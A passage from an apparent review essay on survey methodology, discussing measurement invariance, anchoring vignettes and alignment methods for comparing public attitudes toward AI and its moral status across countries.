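Both models passed the test for equal loadings. Requiring equal intercepts lowered the index by 0.015 in the first model, which failed, and by 0.009 in the second, which narrowly passed. But the two attitudes in the second model correlate at 0.96, so they are almost the same thing. Jungherr and colleagues sensibly advise readers to treat the country averages as approximate. Their main conclusions are about which beliefs go with support for military AI, and equal loadings are enough for those.

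Intercepts can differ even within one country. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) tested whether questions about the threat of AI worked the same way for different applications of AI. Equal loadings passed the test (p = 0.052), but equal intercepts failed (p = 0.008). The scale passed only when two of the intercepts were allowed to differ (p = 0.094).

In *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, Olpak (2026) reviewed 51 studies of scales for attitudes to AI and urged researchers to prioritize testing measurement invariance and validating scales across cultures. Scales with the same label often measured different things. For example, one two-part scale separated positive from negative attitudes, while another separated effects on work from clinical benefits.

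Adapting a scale for even one new country can require changes. Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025), in *GAAIS-J*, translated a widely used scale into Japanese, had it translated back and asked experts to review it. They then tested it on 3,689 people and had to drop one question because its factor loading was too low.

Researchers sometimes compare countries without testing whether the questions mean the same in each. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* reports that German participants were more positive about AI than Serbian ones, by 0.56 points, and acknowledges that nobody had checked for measurement invariance. *Conditional Values* (2026) covers attitudes to AI in 24 countries and includes several checks. For example, the results hardly changed when the analysis used only the survey items with enough answers in every country. However,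 the paper states that such checks do not establish that the questions work the same way in different languages.

No published study appears to have tested measurement invariance across countries for questions about the moral status of AI. The closest work, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked two questions each on agency, experience, moral responsibility and the capacity to be wronged, and found that a model with four separate attitudes fitted the answers much better than simpler models. This supports treating the capacity to be wronged as a distinct idea, but not comparing average scores for it between countries. The five-country study of AI consciousness described earlier did compare countries. English is widely used in all five, which should limit translation problems, but people in different countries may still use the response scales differently.

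*Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries (2026)* recommends reading its country results on social liberalism as a ranking rather than as exact measurements. Even this may not be cautious enough, because in the example at the start of this section, a difference in intercepts turned a tie between two countries into a clear ranking.

### What researchers can do about it

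Before a survey begins, researchers can ask a few people in each country to explain the questions in their own words. These cognitive interviews would quickly reveal that some French speakers took "conscience" to mean a sense of right and wrong. They are cheap and probably the best place to start. But twenty interviews are too few to measure how far a misunderstanding shifts a national average, and a person who has never thought about AI consciousness may invent a definition to satisfy the interviewer.

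Anchoring vignettes go further by having everyone rate the same short story on the same scale. For example:

> Nia is a program that controls a small robot. It records any damage to the robot and gives up rewards to avoid more. Its owner damages the robot every day for fun. How wrong is this, from 1 to 7?

Suppose the story about harming Nia gets an average rating of 4.0 in country A and 4.8 in country B. The earlier question about harming AI systems had averages of 3.5 and 4.3, so both countries rate harming AI systems in general 0.5 points below harming Nia, and the apparent difference between them disappears. In practice, researchers usually adjust each person's answer separately, by recording whether their answer to the main question is above, below or equal to their rating of the story.

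The correction assumes that people use the scale the same way for both questions, and that the story represents the same thing to everyone. The second assumption is reasonable for health, where a story about a man who can't climb the stairs without resting specifies how mobile he is. Nia's story specifies what the program does, but not how much it matters. If people in B really care more about such programs, their 4.8 reflects that concern, and subtracting it removes the difference the survey was meant to find. Stories about wrongs between humans, such as breaking a promise to a friend, would avoid this problem and could still show how people use the word "wrong". Countries may differ about promises too, so using several stories on unrelated subjects would be safer.

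Concrete questions avoid some of the terms that are hard to translate, such as "moral status". A survey could ask whether people have ever apologised to a chatbot, or whether a company should have to keep a copy of a system that asks not to be deleted. But an apology may express concern in one country and ordinary manners in another, and a person who wants to keep the copy may be thinking of its value to customers.

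Statistical corrections can help after the survey. Under partial invariance, researchers let the intercepts of a few faulty questions differ between countries and use the others to compare averages. Using only the two matching statements in the German and British questionnaires is a crude version of this, and it halves the gap. Identifying the faulty pair still required reading the German text, because the numbers showed only that two statements had large gaps and two had small ones.

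The alignment method suits surveys of many countries. It estimates country averages that leave most intercepts and loadings nearly equal and only a few very different. According to *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, a measure of support for liberal democracy failed the conventional test, but alignment made it approximately comparable across sixty countries. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), however, applied alignment to a global survey of trust in scientists and found signs that even approximate invariance did not hold. The question about how qualified scientists are, for instance, worked differently in Italy and Taiwan. Neither alignment nor partial invariance can detect a response habit that raises every answer by the same amount.

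Comparisons within a country are much less affected by differences in translation or in how readily people agree. Researchers could ask whether people who use chatbots every day grant them more moral status than other people in their country do, and then see whether the same gap appears in other countries. They could also ask each person about a chatbot, a beetle and a dog in identical words. A milder translation of "wrong" or a habit of agreeing would tend to raise all three answers, so it would be less likely to change whether people rank the chatbot above the beetle.
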